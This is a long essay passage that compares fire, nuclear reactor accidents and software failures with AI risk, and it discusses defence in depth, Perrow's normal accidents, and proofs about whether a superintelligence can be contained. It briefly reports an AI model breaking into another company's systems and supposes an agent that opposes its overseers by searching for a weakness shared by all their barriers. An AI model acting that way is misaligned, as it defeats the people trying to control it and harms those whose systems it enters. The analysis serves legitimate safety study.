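Above a certain intensity, suppression hardly works. Intensity is the heat that each metre of a fire's front releases per second. Crews with hand tools can attack the front directly up to about 400 kilowatts per metre, according to the Forest Encyclopedia. *Extreme Fire Behaviour* (Viegas, 2023) quotes a definition of extreme wildfire that starts at 10,000 kilowatts per metre, 25 times as much. Such a front also advances more than 50 metres a minute and throws embers over a kilometre ahead.

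The most intense fires can alter the weather around them. As Edwards explains in *Wildfires in Europe Can Create "Fire Clouds" That May Trigger Lightning*, hot air and smoke rise, expand and cool until their water vapour condenses into cloud. The condensation releases more heat, which pushes the cloud higher, and it may grow into a thunderstorm called a pyrocumulonimbus. The rising column draws in air along the ground from every side, and this wind brings the fire more oxygen and can suddenly change its direction. The column also lifts burning bark and branches that may land far outside the fire's perimeter, and lightning from the cloud can start more fires. Rain from the cloud occasionally helps put out the flames. When the storm decays, its downdraft can spread the fire in directions that are hard to predict, as the atmospheric scientist Kyle Hilburn explains in Scientific American.

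According to the International Association of Wildland Fire, one of these blow-ups can last three hours and typically burns 50 to 100 square kilometres, with little opportunity to suppress it. *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025) models a feedback between fire and atmosphere that produces eruptive growth even in light winds.

Forecasters cannot yet reliably warn of the storms that wildfires create. Lightning started Utah's Widemouth 2 fire on 27 July 2026, and it stayed fairly small until 2 August, when it more than doubled in size. It produced several fire clouds within a day, according to NASA's *Chasing Fire Clouds in Utah* (2026). That summer NASA flew research aircraft through and above such clouds, partly in the hope of warning crews about a downdraft in time for them to withdraw. One of the project's leaders said that scientists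 still did not know whether the fire's intensity or the atmosphere above it drives these storms.

### Tegmark's argument about mistakes

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark uses fire to illustrate how people have kept technology beneficial: "We invented fire, repeatedly messing up, and then invented the fire extinguisher". In an interview with PRI (2017), he said the same of cars, which people crashed many times before they invented the seat belt and the airbag. He describes a race between technology's growing power and the wisdom with which people manage it. He does not want to stop technology, but he thinks people can't win this race by learning from mistakes once a single mistake can do too much damage. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he argues that people need to get nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI right the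 first time.

His argument depends on what is left after the mistake. The Great Fire went out after about four days, when the wind had dropped and Londoners had blown up enough houses to make gaps it could not cross. Parliament still stood in Westminster, and the rest of the country could supply materials and money. People dispute whether we would get only one try with a superintelligent system, but if its first large failure left nobody able to correct it, nobody could respond with anything like the Act of 1667.

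The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He replied that technology has mostly advanced gradually, and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent variations on them. If AI develops this way, small accidents should come before large ones, and people can learn from the small ones. Some have already happened, such as the OpenAI model's break-in at another company in July 2026.

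The history of fire only partly supports Hanson's reply. Small accidents help only if people act on them, and London had plenty of warnings before the fire of 1666. For the reply to hold, small accidents must also have much the same causes as large ones. A crew that has put out hundreds of brush fires has learned little about a fire that makes its own wind. The suppression bias suggests that experience could mislead AI developers too. If they fix the failures that are easiest to notice, the remaining ones will mostly be hard to notice, and a falling number of incidents could be mistaken for safety. This is only an analogy, and it doesn't show how common such hidden failures are.

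London's experience also complicates Tegmark's account of how people learn. The old ban on wood and thatch was sound, and the authorities had worked it out without first losing the whole city, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to prepare for a danger. But getting people to comply was much harder and took a catastrophe.

### The six questions applied to fire

People can predict how fires behave in general better than they can predict a particular fire, especially an extreme one. Fuel, terrain and weather explain a good deal, but Xu and colleagues found that public data from the day a fire is discovered only partly predict whether it will escape. The best of their 16 models scored 53% on a measure where random guessing would score about 8% and a perfect ranking 100%.

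Fires are usually easy to see once they have grown, although smoke can hide the fire front from the people closest to it. Satellites can miss small ones. Xu and colleagues could match only 1,738 satellite heat detections to their 38,128 fires on the day of discovery. Crews can usually act in time, except against the fast fires that do most of the damage.

A fire has no plan to oppose the people fighting it, even when it creates its own thunderstorm. A change in the wind can send flames straight at a crew, but the wind would have changed without the crew there. A fire does not wait for the helicopters to leave or look for a way around a firebreak. If firefighters burn off the vegetation in its path, it has nothing to burn when it reaches the bare ground, and later fires do not learn to avoid the same tactic.

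Once a fire has spread, crews can't stop all of it at once. They must deal with every spot fire separately, and one surviving ember may be enough to start the fire again. But each new fire needs its own fuel, and all of them end when the fuel runs out or enough rain falls.

Tests of materials stay useful because the chemistry of fire does not change. A brick wall that would have stopped a fire in 1667 will stop the same fire today. Landscapes, however, change as fuel builds up, the climate dries and grass replaces forest. A valley's past fires then become a poor guide to its next one, partly because people put so many of them out.

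## Nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction was made slow enough to steer

A fire spreads from its edge, so a crew usually has some minutes to surround it, whereas a nuclear chain reaction grows throughout its fuel at once. People can run more than 400 power reactors because a small fraction of the neutrons appear some time after fission. If all the neutrons appeared at the moment of fission, the reaction could multiply thousands of times over in a second, too fast to control by moving rods in and out.

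### The multiplication factor and the late neutrons

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the split releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows exponentially above 1. Operators change *k* with control rods made of a material that absorbs neutrons, such as cadmium or boron. To raise the power, they pull the rods out until *k* is slightly above 1, wait, and push them back.

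How long they can wait depends on the time between generations. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they are released at the moment of fission. In an ordinary reactor, a prompt generation takes between 0.00001 and 0.0001 seconds, according to the US Department of Energy (DOE) in *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993). Even at 0.0001 seconds, there are 10,000 generations a second. If *k* is 1.001, each generation is only 0.1% larger than the last, but after 10,000 generations the reaction is about 22,000 times larger. A reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach about 22,000 megawatts within a second, more than four times the heat output of the largest power reactors.

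But 65 of every 10,000 neutrons from uranium-235 come from fission fragments that release them only later, when they decay. The average delay is 12.5 seconds, as DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) explains, and it dominates the average generation time:

0.9935 × 0.0001 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.081 s

At that pace the reactor goes through about 12 generations a second. With *k* still at 1.001, its power grows by 1.2% a second and takes nearly a minute to double. American physicists measured these late neutrons during the war by bombarding uranium with a cyclotron, switching it off and counting the neutrons that still came out. The slowest group they found had a half-life of about 57 seconds, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

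The late neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. When *k* is 1.001, 1,000 neutrons lead to 1,001 in the next generation, of which about 994 or 995 are prompt. The reaction would die out on prompt neutrons alone, so it can grow only once the late ones arrive. At a *k* of about 1.0065, a state engineers call prompt critical, the prompt neutrons replace the whole previous generation by themselves, and the reaction no longer depends on the late ones. The DOE warns in *Stable Period Equation* (1993) that power could then rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second, and that a reactor that even comes near this point is likely to suffer damage.

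Below that point, the time *T* in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7 is roughly

*T* = (β − ρ) / (λρ)

Here β is the delayed fraction, ρ is the excess (*k* − 1)/*k*, and λ is the rate at which the fragments decay, about 0.1 per second. In an example from DOE's *Reactor Startup Rate* (1993), β is 0.0070 and *k* is 1.0025, which gives 18.1 seconds. With the same constants, an excess of 0.001 gives 60 seconds and an excess of 0.006 gives less than 2. Six times the excess makes the reaction grow 36 times as fast, so an operator who extrapolates from small adjustments will badly underestimate the effect of large ones.

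This margin is set by the fuel rather than by the reactor's designers, and for plutonium-239 it is only about a third as wide. Designers can, however, choose what happens when a reactor crosses it. Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mentions TRIGA research reactors, which operators make prompt critical on purpose to produce short pulses. The chain reaction weakens as their special fuel heats up, so each pulse ends before an operator could react. This is a fail-safe device of the kind Wiener discussed, built for a danger its designers already understood.

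### Chicago Pile-1

The first reactor had no such fuel. Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built it in a squash court under a sports stand, from almost 400 tons of graphite bricks and about 40 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. It had no radiation shielding and no cooling system, according to DOE's *CP-1 Goes Critical*.

On 2 December 1942 the team had four ways to stop the reaction. George Weil stood on the floor and moved the last control rod by hand. A second rod would drive itself in if the neutron count passed a preset level. A third, known as Zip, hung on a rope, and Norman Hilberry waited on the balcony with an axe to cut the rope. Three men stood above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* calls them the "suicide squad". Shortly before lunch the automatic rod dropped into the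 pile and stopped the reaction, because someone had set its threshold too low.

That afternoon Fermi let *k* reach 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way to prompt critical. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and the pile reached about half a watt before he had the Zip rod put back. Without the late neutrons, the same excess would have multiplied the power about 400-fold every second, too fast for Hilberry to stop it with his axe.

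In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that Fermi's pile was safe because he understood it, even though he cut corners by modern standards. They write that no number of inspectors and rulebooks could have made up for not understanding how the neutrons behaved. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium was inert. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood fission.

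Physicists did understand the reaction before they started it, but that understanding came from a lot of cautious testing. Allardice and Trapnell (1946), in *The First Pile*, report that the physicists built 30 smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction. They also took measurements as the final pile grew and found that it would go critical at a smaller size than planned. Fermi could predict that size days ahead, almost to the brick. This worked because the same law holds on both sides of the threshold, so a pile with a *k* of 0.99 is good evidence about one with a *k* of 1.0006.

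Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the radioactivity rose 16,000-fold, which assumes 28 minutes of steady doubling. Xconomy's *Entering the New Atomic World* reports a run of four and a half minutes, enough for only a fivefold rise, though Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds with either figure.

The claim that a reactor "explodes" if *k* rises a further 0.65% is too strong as a general rule, as the TRIGA reactors show, but it was about right for the reactor at Chernobyl.

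### Chernobyl and the button that made things worse

The Soviet RBMK reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry off heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so a rise in power made more steam, which could raise the power further. With fresh fuel this feedback was harmless. Once the fuel had aged, a complete loss of water would have raised reactivity by four to five times the delayed neutron fraction, far beyond prompt critical, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The design documents listed a loss of water as reducing reactivity with both fresh and aged fuel.

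The control rods also had a flaw. A length of graphite hung below each one, with water beneath it. When a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up. Fully inserting a rod took 18 seconds.

On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl were running a safety test to see whether a turbine spinning down after a power failure could keep the cooling pumps going. The grid controller had asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor had spent about 11 hours at half power. Soon after midnight its output collapsed to 30 megawatts. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise the power. They could get it back only to 200 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test even though the plan called for 700.

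The rules required the Chernobyl operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that they had only 8. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number and was about 50 metres from their desk. They also thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that withdrawing the rods strengthened the steam feedback.

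The last minute went as follows:

- 01:23:04: The test begins, and four of the eight main pumps start to slow. For about half a minute the readings stay within the expected limits.
- 01:23:40: An operator presses the emergency stop button. Investigators never established why.
- 01:23:43: Alarms show the power rising too fast.
- 01:23:49: A signal indicates that a fuel channel has burst. The rods jam about halfway down.

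The rods needed 18 seconds but had only nine, and for the first few seconds they were probably adding to the reaction. The IAEA's advisers thought this was likely to have been decisive. They could not be certain what started the surge, but said the cause hardly mattered because a pump failure or a burst channel could have had much the same result.

The popular account of Chernobyl, in which reckless operators switched off the safety systems, comes largely from what Soviet experts told the IAEA in 1986. The agency's advisers withdrew much of it six years later. The chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling, and its absence did not affect the outcome. Normal procedures at low power required the staff to block the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, and leaving it active might only have destroyed the reactor sooner. The protection against low water had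 stayed on. The advisers still blamed the operators for improvising a new test with the rods in a dangerous position, but they put more weight on the reactor's design.

People in the Soviet nuclear industry already knew about the problem with the rods. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered it in 1983, and the chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but never made them, apparently because many people thought the conditions that would make it dangerous would not arise. Understanding the problem was not enough to keep people safe, because the operators in the control room did not know what others in the industry knew.

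After the accident, engineers permanently added absorbers to the remaining RBMK cores, which weakened the steam feedback. They also made the control rods move faster and introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection. The absorbers reduce the hazard itself, whereas the two-key system relies on the people who hold the keys. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues for remedies like the absorbers, an approach known as inherently safe design, and finds that AI research neglects it.

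### Fukushima, where "off" was not off

When the earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. But fission fragments keep decaying after a shutdown, and at the moment of shutdown they give off about 6% or 7% of a reactor's full heat. This heat fades over hours and days, during which the fuel needs constant cooling. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by the plant's operator, TEPCO, attributes the accident to the failure to cool the fuel.

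According to NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), the earthquake damaged the power lines to the site, and the tsunami then wrecked much of the equipment there. Without electricity the staff could not keep the water circulating, and three cores melted. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. In the foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that people in Japan had widely assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Planners had assumed that a plant would never lose all power for long, and had not considered a crisis in several reactors at once.

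### Defence in depth and the arithmetic of risk

Nuclear engineers use several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel or pressure tubes hold those tubes, and in most designs a concrete building encloses the reactor. There are also backup pumps, backup power and evacuation plans. Adding backups can make total failure much less likely. If each of three backup generators fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million.

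Backups help much less if one event can disable them all. Suppose a plant has three generators in its basement, and on one occasion in 1,000 a flood drowns them all. The chance of losing all three is then about one in 1,000, and a fourth generator in the same basement hardly changes it. Fukushima had layers of protection, but one natural disaster removed several at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues similarly that no single AI safety technique is reliable enough, so developers need several, and that the benefit depends on whether the techniques share weaknesses. Two monitors built from the same model, for instance, may well miss the same things.

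Engineers also try to estimate the probability of an accident for the whole plant. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a 1975 US study, known as WASH-1400, as the first to do this systematically. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a safeguard's failure to the broken parts that could cause it. With a failure rate for every part, analysts can add up the probabilities of thousands of paths to an accident. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted such a figure partly to reassure the public.

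Estimating the risk of an accident lets regulators set a target for it. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Its working benchmark for serious core damage is one case per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five cores have melted or blown apart, or about one per 4,000 years. Most of those reactors were old designs outside the United States, so the comparison is rough. Because a risk estimate covers only the accident sequences that analysts thought of, regulators also use a deterministic method, in which the designer has to show that the plant survives a fixed list of severe accidents, however improbable.

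Nobody could fill in such a tree for an AI agent today. Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate from thousands of similar valves, but they have no comparable record for predicting whether a new model will exceed its instructions, and the next model may behave differently.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem. He started from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, but nobody had foreseen their combined effect.

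Perrow's *Normal Accidents* sorted technologies by two properties, complexity and tight coupling, which *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) explains and applies to AI. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody expects and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly spreads to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for a sick professor. A railway is tightly coupled but simple enough to follow. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow held that such systems will eventually have a major accident however well people run them. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds more parts that can interact. The Chernobyl disaster, which began with a test of a safety measure, seems to be an example.

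Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, objected that some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. These organisations treat small errors as warnings, train constantly and, in an emergency, let the person nearest the problem decide. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

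Both theories are hard to refute. A plant that has had no accidents may still have one, and an organisation that has one can lose the label "high-reliability" afterwards. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both theories against near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow. Bianchi and colleagues think that Chernobyl happened much as Perrow had described, but the IAEA's evidence supports his critics at least as well. The rod flaw had been discovered three years earlier, so it was not an unforeseeable interaction, and a competent organisation would have repaired it.

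The Berkeley findings are less reassuring for AI than they seem, because carrier crews repeat the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Bianchi and colleagues judged in 2023 that AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. Agents have changed that by passing work to tools and other agents without waiting. One remedy Bianchi and colleagues proposed is a screen that asks the user to confirm an action, which loosens the coupling but reduces the agent's autonomy.

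### How far the comparison with AI goes

Self-modifying AI most resembles nuclear fission in its potential to amplify itself. Fission releases neutrons that cause more fission, and AI that helps to build its successor might similarly speed up its own improvement. In *Don't Worry*, the researcher Anders Sandberg compares claims that AI is too unreliable to improve itself with old assurances that a nuclear chain reaction could not happen. Uranium in the ground does not undergo a runaway reaction, but engineers deliberately created conditions that allowed a chain reaction. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that runaway AI improvement is impossible, but it does not make a runaway likely, because many self-reinforcing processes level off early.

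Fermi could tell the two cases apart by measuring *k*. AI research has no agreed counterpart to *k*, and nobody knows whether it has a threshold like the 0.65%. A reactor's late neutrons come from the fuel, and an operator cannot make them arrive sooner. But the delays in AI development come from training runs, experiments and people's approval, and a company that shortens them gains on its competitors.

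A reactor's physics is well known, although a reactor can change after testing. A test of an RBMK with fresh fuel would have shown that the steam feedback was harmless, but months later it no longer was. Still, physicists could calculate how the core would change, and the staff of another plant worked out the missing rod figure from recorded data. The general performance of AI models still follows predictable trends as developers scale them up, according to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025). But developers cannot use those trends to predict what an agent will do after it has rewritten its own instructions or weights.

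Makrehchi argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, and that the main difference is how fast the two spread. Fission needs rare materials and large installations, while anyone can copy a model's weights once they are public. Like public weights, the fallout from Chernobyl cannot be recalled, but it decays and does not replicate.

Many researchers draw on the nuclear industry's institutions rather than its physics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals for risk thresholds agreed in advance, a stronger safety culture, liability law and compulsory incident reporting. It also lists obstacles, such as black-box models and safety goals that may be ambiguous. Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these proposals to copy, because it doesn't require understanding how a model works. But a report helps only if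 someone acts on it, and nobody acted on the warning from Ignalina.

A reactor has no aims, so it cannot wait for its operators to relax their safeguards or behave well only while inspectors are present. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* is about weapons rather than reactors, but it draws the same distinction. In every Cold War metaphor, people are the players and fission is the thing they handle, and Kluth asks what happens when AI models become players themselves. This difference matters for defence in depth. The tsunami at Fukushima reached whatever equipment stood low enough, but an agent that opposed its overseers could look for a weakness shared by all their barriers.

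## Ordinary software that did what it was told

Software ought to be the easiest technology to control, because people write every instruction in an ordinary program, whereas a reactor follows physical laws that nobody wrote. Ada Lovelace gave the classic reason in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine cannot originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

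Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who denied this mistakenly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who learns a fact sees at once everything that follows from it. His small program on the Manchester computer took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

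Mark Halpern defends Lovelace in The American Scholar, arguing that everything a computer does results from its program, whether or not the programmer intended it. But he grants that a designer can add so many layers of processing that nobody can foresee what the system will do. As with Samuel's reply to Wiener, being right about where a program's behaviour comes from does not give people control of it.

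The owner of Turing's program could run it on a new number to see its answer. Such a test is harmless when the program just displays its answer on a screen, but testing a program that buys shares means buying real shares, unless someone has built a simulated market to test it in.

### Three programs that got away

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers on a network. He wanted to gauge the network's size, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), which compares the worm with the break-in of July 2026.

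Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed. Several copies would slow a machine down, so each new copy checked whether the machine already had one. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by making a clean machine report that it had a copy, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 explained that he had underestimated how often copies would try the same machine. If they tried it 70 times in an hour, it gained about ten more copies, each of which looked for more machines to infect. Morris had also expected ordinary restarts to clear the copies away, but people restarted such machines only every week or two. Like a reactor operator, he was relying on a balance between growth and loss, but he hadn't measured the rate of either.

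Within hours the worm had reached about 6,000 machines, or roughly a tenth of the internet, though Morris's friend Paul Graham says the tenth was a guess and that he was there when someone made it. The worm destroyed no files, but it made many machines too slow to use.

Morris could not stop the worm once he had released it. He considered sending a second worm after the first. He had a friend post anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Nobody was in charge of the response. Administrators disconnected their machines, while researchers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the program overnight and sent out fixes. They had the worst of it under control within a day or two. The Foundation for American Innovation credits the recovery to a handful of people who happened to have each other's phone numbers. The Computer Emergency Response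 Team, which Carnegie Mellon University set up afterwards to coordinate such efforts, began with four part-time workers.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had full control of its own machines but took 45 minutes to stop them. Its software split each large order into small ones and sent them to the market until the large order was complete. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using a new version, which a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. Nobody had checked the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so that signal now started the old function on the eighth server.

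When the market opened, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and activated the old Power Peg function. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight's engineers had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, almost $10 million a minute, and the SEC later put it above $460 million.

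Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but the firm did not treat such messages as alarms. When the trouble began, staff guessed that the new version was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. As at Chernobyl, the operators made the problem worse with a remedy that would have made sense if they had been right about the cause. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

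At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, but repairing the damage took more than a week. The update was for Falcon, CrowdStrike's software that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can halt the whole machine. The update was a small file that described new things for Falcon to look for. It called for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read the wrong part of memory and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file through. Earlier files had not caused a crash because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon had never needed to read it.

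CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Fixing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take more than 2 million hours. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike reported that nearly all the affected machines were running again.

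CrowdStrike had sent the file everywhere at once because attackers change their methods quickly, so security software has to change quickly too. Releasing it to a few thousand machines first would have exposed the error with little damage, but it would also have left everyone else unprotected for longer. The company adopted staged releases afterwards.

Software spreads more easily than fire or nuclear technology, since a program can reach millions of machines within an hour at almost no cost. A correction can spread as fast as the fault did, but this helps much less when the fault has blocked the network or stopped the machines from starting. People recovered from all three accidents with better versions of methods they already had, such as alarms that someone reads, a complete check of every server, or a trial on a few machines first.

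### Viruses that rewrote themselves

Programs that change themselves are much older than today's AI agents. Turing expected machines that would observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their programs to achieve some purpose better, and he called this a possibility of the near future. It seems paradoxical that a machine's rules could change, since they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. Turing answered that learning changes only the lesser rules, while the rules that govern learning stay fixed. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States, under which Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws.

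The best-known self-changing programs are computer viruses. Early antivirus software searched files for a virus's signature, a sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy. From the late 1980s, some virus writers hid the signature by scrambling most of the virus differently each time it copied itself. Antivirus companies then searched for the short routine that unscrambled it, until virus writers varied that too. By about 2000, some viruses rewrote their whole code with each copy, replacing instructions with others that had the same effect. Antivirus companies learned to run a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no harm, and watch what it did instead of examining its code.

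This second approach worked because the viruses changed their code but not what they did. Tests of the code went out of date with every copy, but a researcher who had understood one copy's behaviour knew how its descendants would behave. The viruses are therefore a weak precedent for an AI agent that changes how it makes decisions. Samuel's checkers program is a closer precedent because learning changed the moves it chose, although it could only play checkers.

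Software that worked against human control existed before AI. Viruses were written to avoid being found and removed, and some also switched off antivirus software. Even Morris's one-in-seven rule was meant to defeat a defence he expected administrators to use. But a person had devised each of these tactics in advance. Once defenders found a countermeasure, the virus could not invent a new tactic, so they had time to prepare until its author wrote another version. The contest was between two groups of people, and it moved at human speed.

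### The limits of checking

Some researchers argue that mathematics itself rules out reliable control of a sufficiently advanced AI. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can answer this question for every program and every input, and Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently. The proof is short:

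1. Suppose that someone has written a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Use the checker to build a new program, Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary asks the checker whether that program would stop when fed its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Feed Contrary its own text. If the checker predicts that it will stop, it runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops.
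4. The checker is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, except trivial ones, which have the same answer for all programs. No general method can decide, for example, whether two programs always give the same results, or whether a password checker accepts only one password. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

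Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses, applied the same reasoning to them in 1984. He imagined a program that runs a virus detector on itself and spreads only if the detector labels it harmless. Either answer would be wrong, so a detector that always gives an answer must miss some viruses or flag some harmless programs. Cohen also pointed out that isolating computers from one another would certainly stop viruses from spreading between them, but few people would want to use isolated computers.

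In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They suppose that someone has written a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that correctly decides whether a program *R*, given data *D* about the world, will harm people. They then describe a program that runs another program *T* on an input *I*, in isolation from the world, and does something harmful after *T* stops. This program harms people only if *T* stops, so anyone with Harm could use it to decide whether *T* stops. Nobody can do that for every *T*, so nobody can have written Harm.

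To connect this result with AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that the state of the world could supply that program with any input. Deciding whether the superintelligence will do harm would then require deciding the question for all programs, which is impossible. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle, though they accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero.

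In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a simpler recommendation, which Alfonseca and colleagues quote, that people never let such an AI out of its confinement. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In one argument, which resembles Turing's proof, someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. It cannot comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This shows that no machine can obey every possible order, but people lose little by being unable to give contradictory orders. A thermostat cannot keep a room at both 18 and 22 degrees, so its owner has to choose. Yampolskiy's wider case draws on results from several other fields and does not depend on this puzzle.

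### What the theorems leave open

The proof about harm would also work for any other action. If the program printed the letter A after running *T*, the same steps would show that no general method can decide whether a program will ever print an A. The theorem therefore applies to Knight's trading software and a phone's calculator app as much as to a superintelligence. In an earlier version of their article, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observed that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Programmers have always worked under this limit, so it cannot be what makes AI agents a new kind of problem, even if it is a real obstacle to controlling them.

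The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

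Alfonseca and colleagues compared containing a superintelligence with finding "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before stopping, among all the programs of a given size that do stop. No single method works for busy beavers of every size, but people have still been able to settle the case of programs with five internal states. In 2016 the best known of these ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians did not know whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled every remaining case and proved, in a proof checked by computer, that no five-state program that stops runs for longer.

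The argument also depends on a very strict definition of containment, under which a control must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A more cautious control could allow only programs that somebody had proved safe. It would reject all the hard cases instead of deciding them, and so would also reject some harmless programs. Ordinary programming tools already do this when they reject code that they cannot confirm is sound, even though it would have run correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues also reason that a checker would have to simulate the program. But a person who reads a program and finds no way for it to send data over a network knows, without running it, that it will not send any.

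CSER's researchers question the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. That argument is weaker now that AI agents with a command line can write a program and run it a moment later, which is partly why people value them. Developers can still limit what those programs can access and how long they run. If they end every program after an hour, they don't need to know whether it would have stopped by itself.

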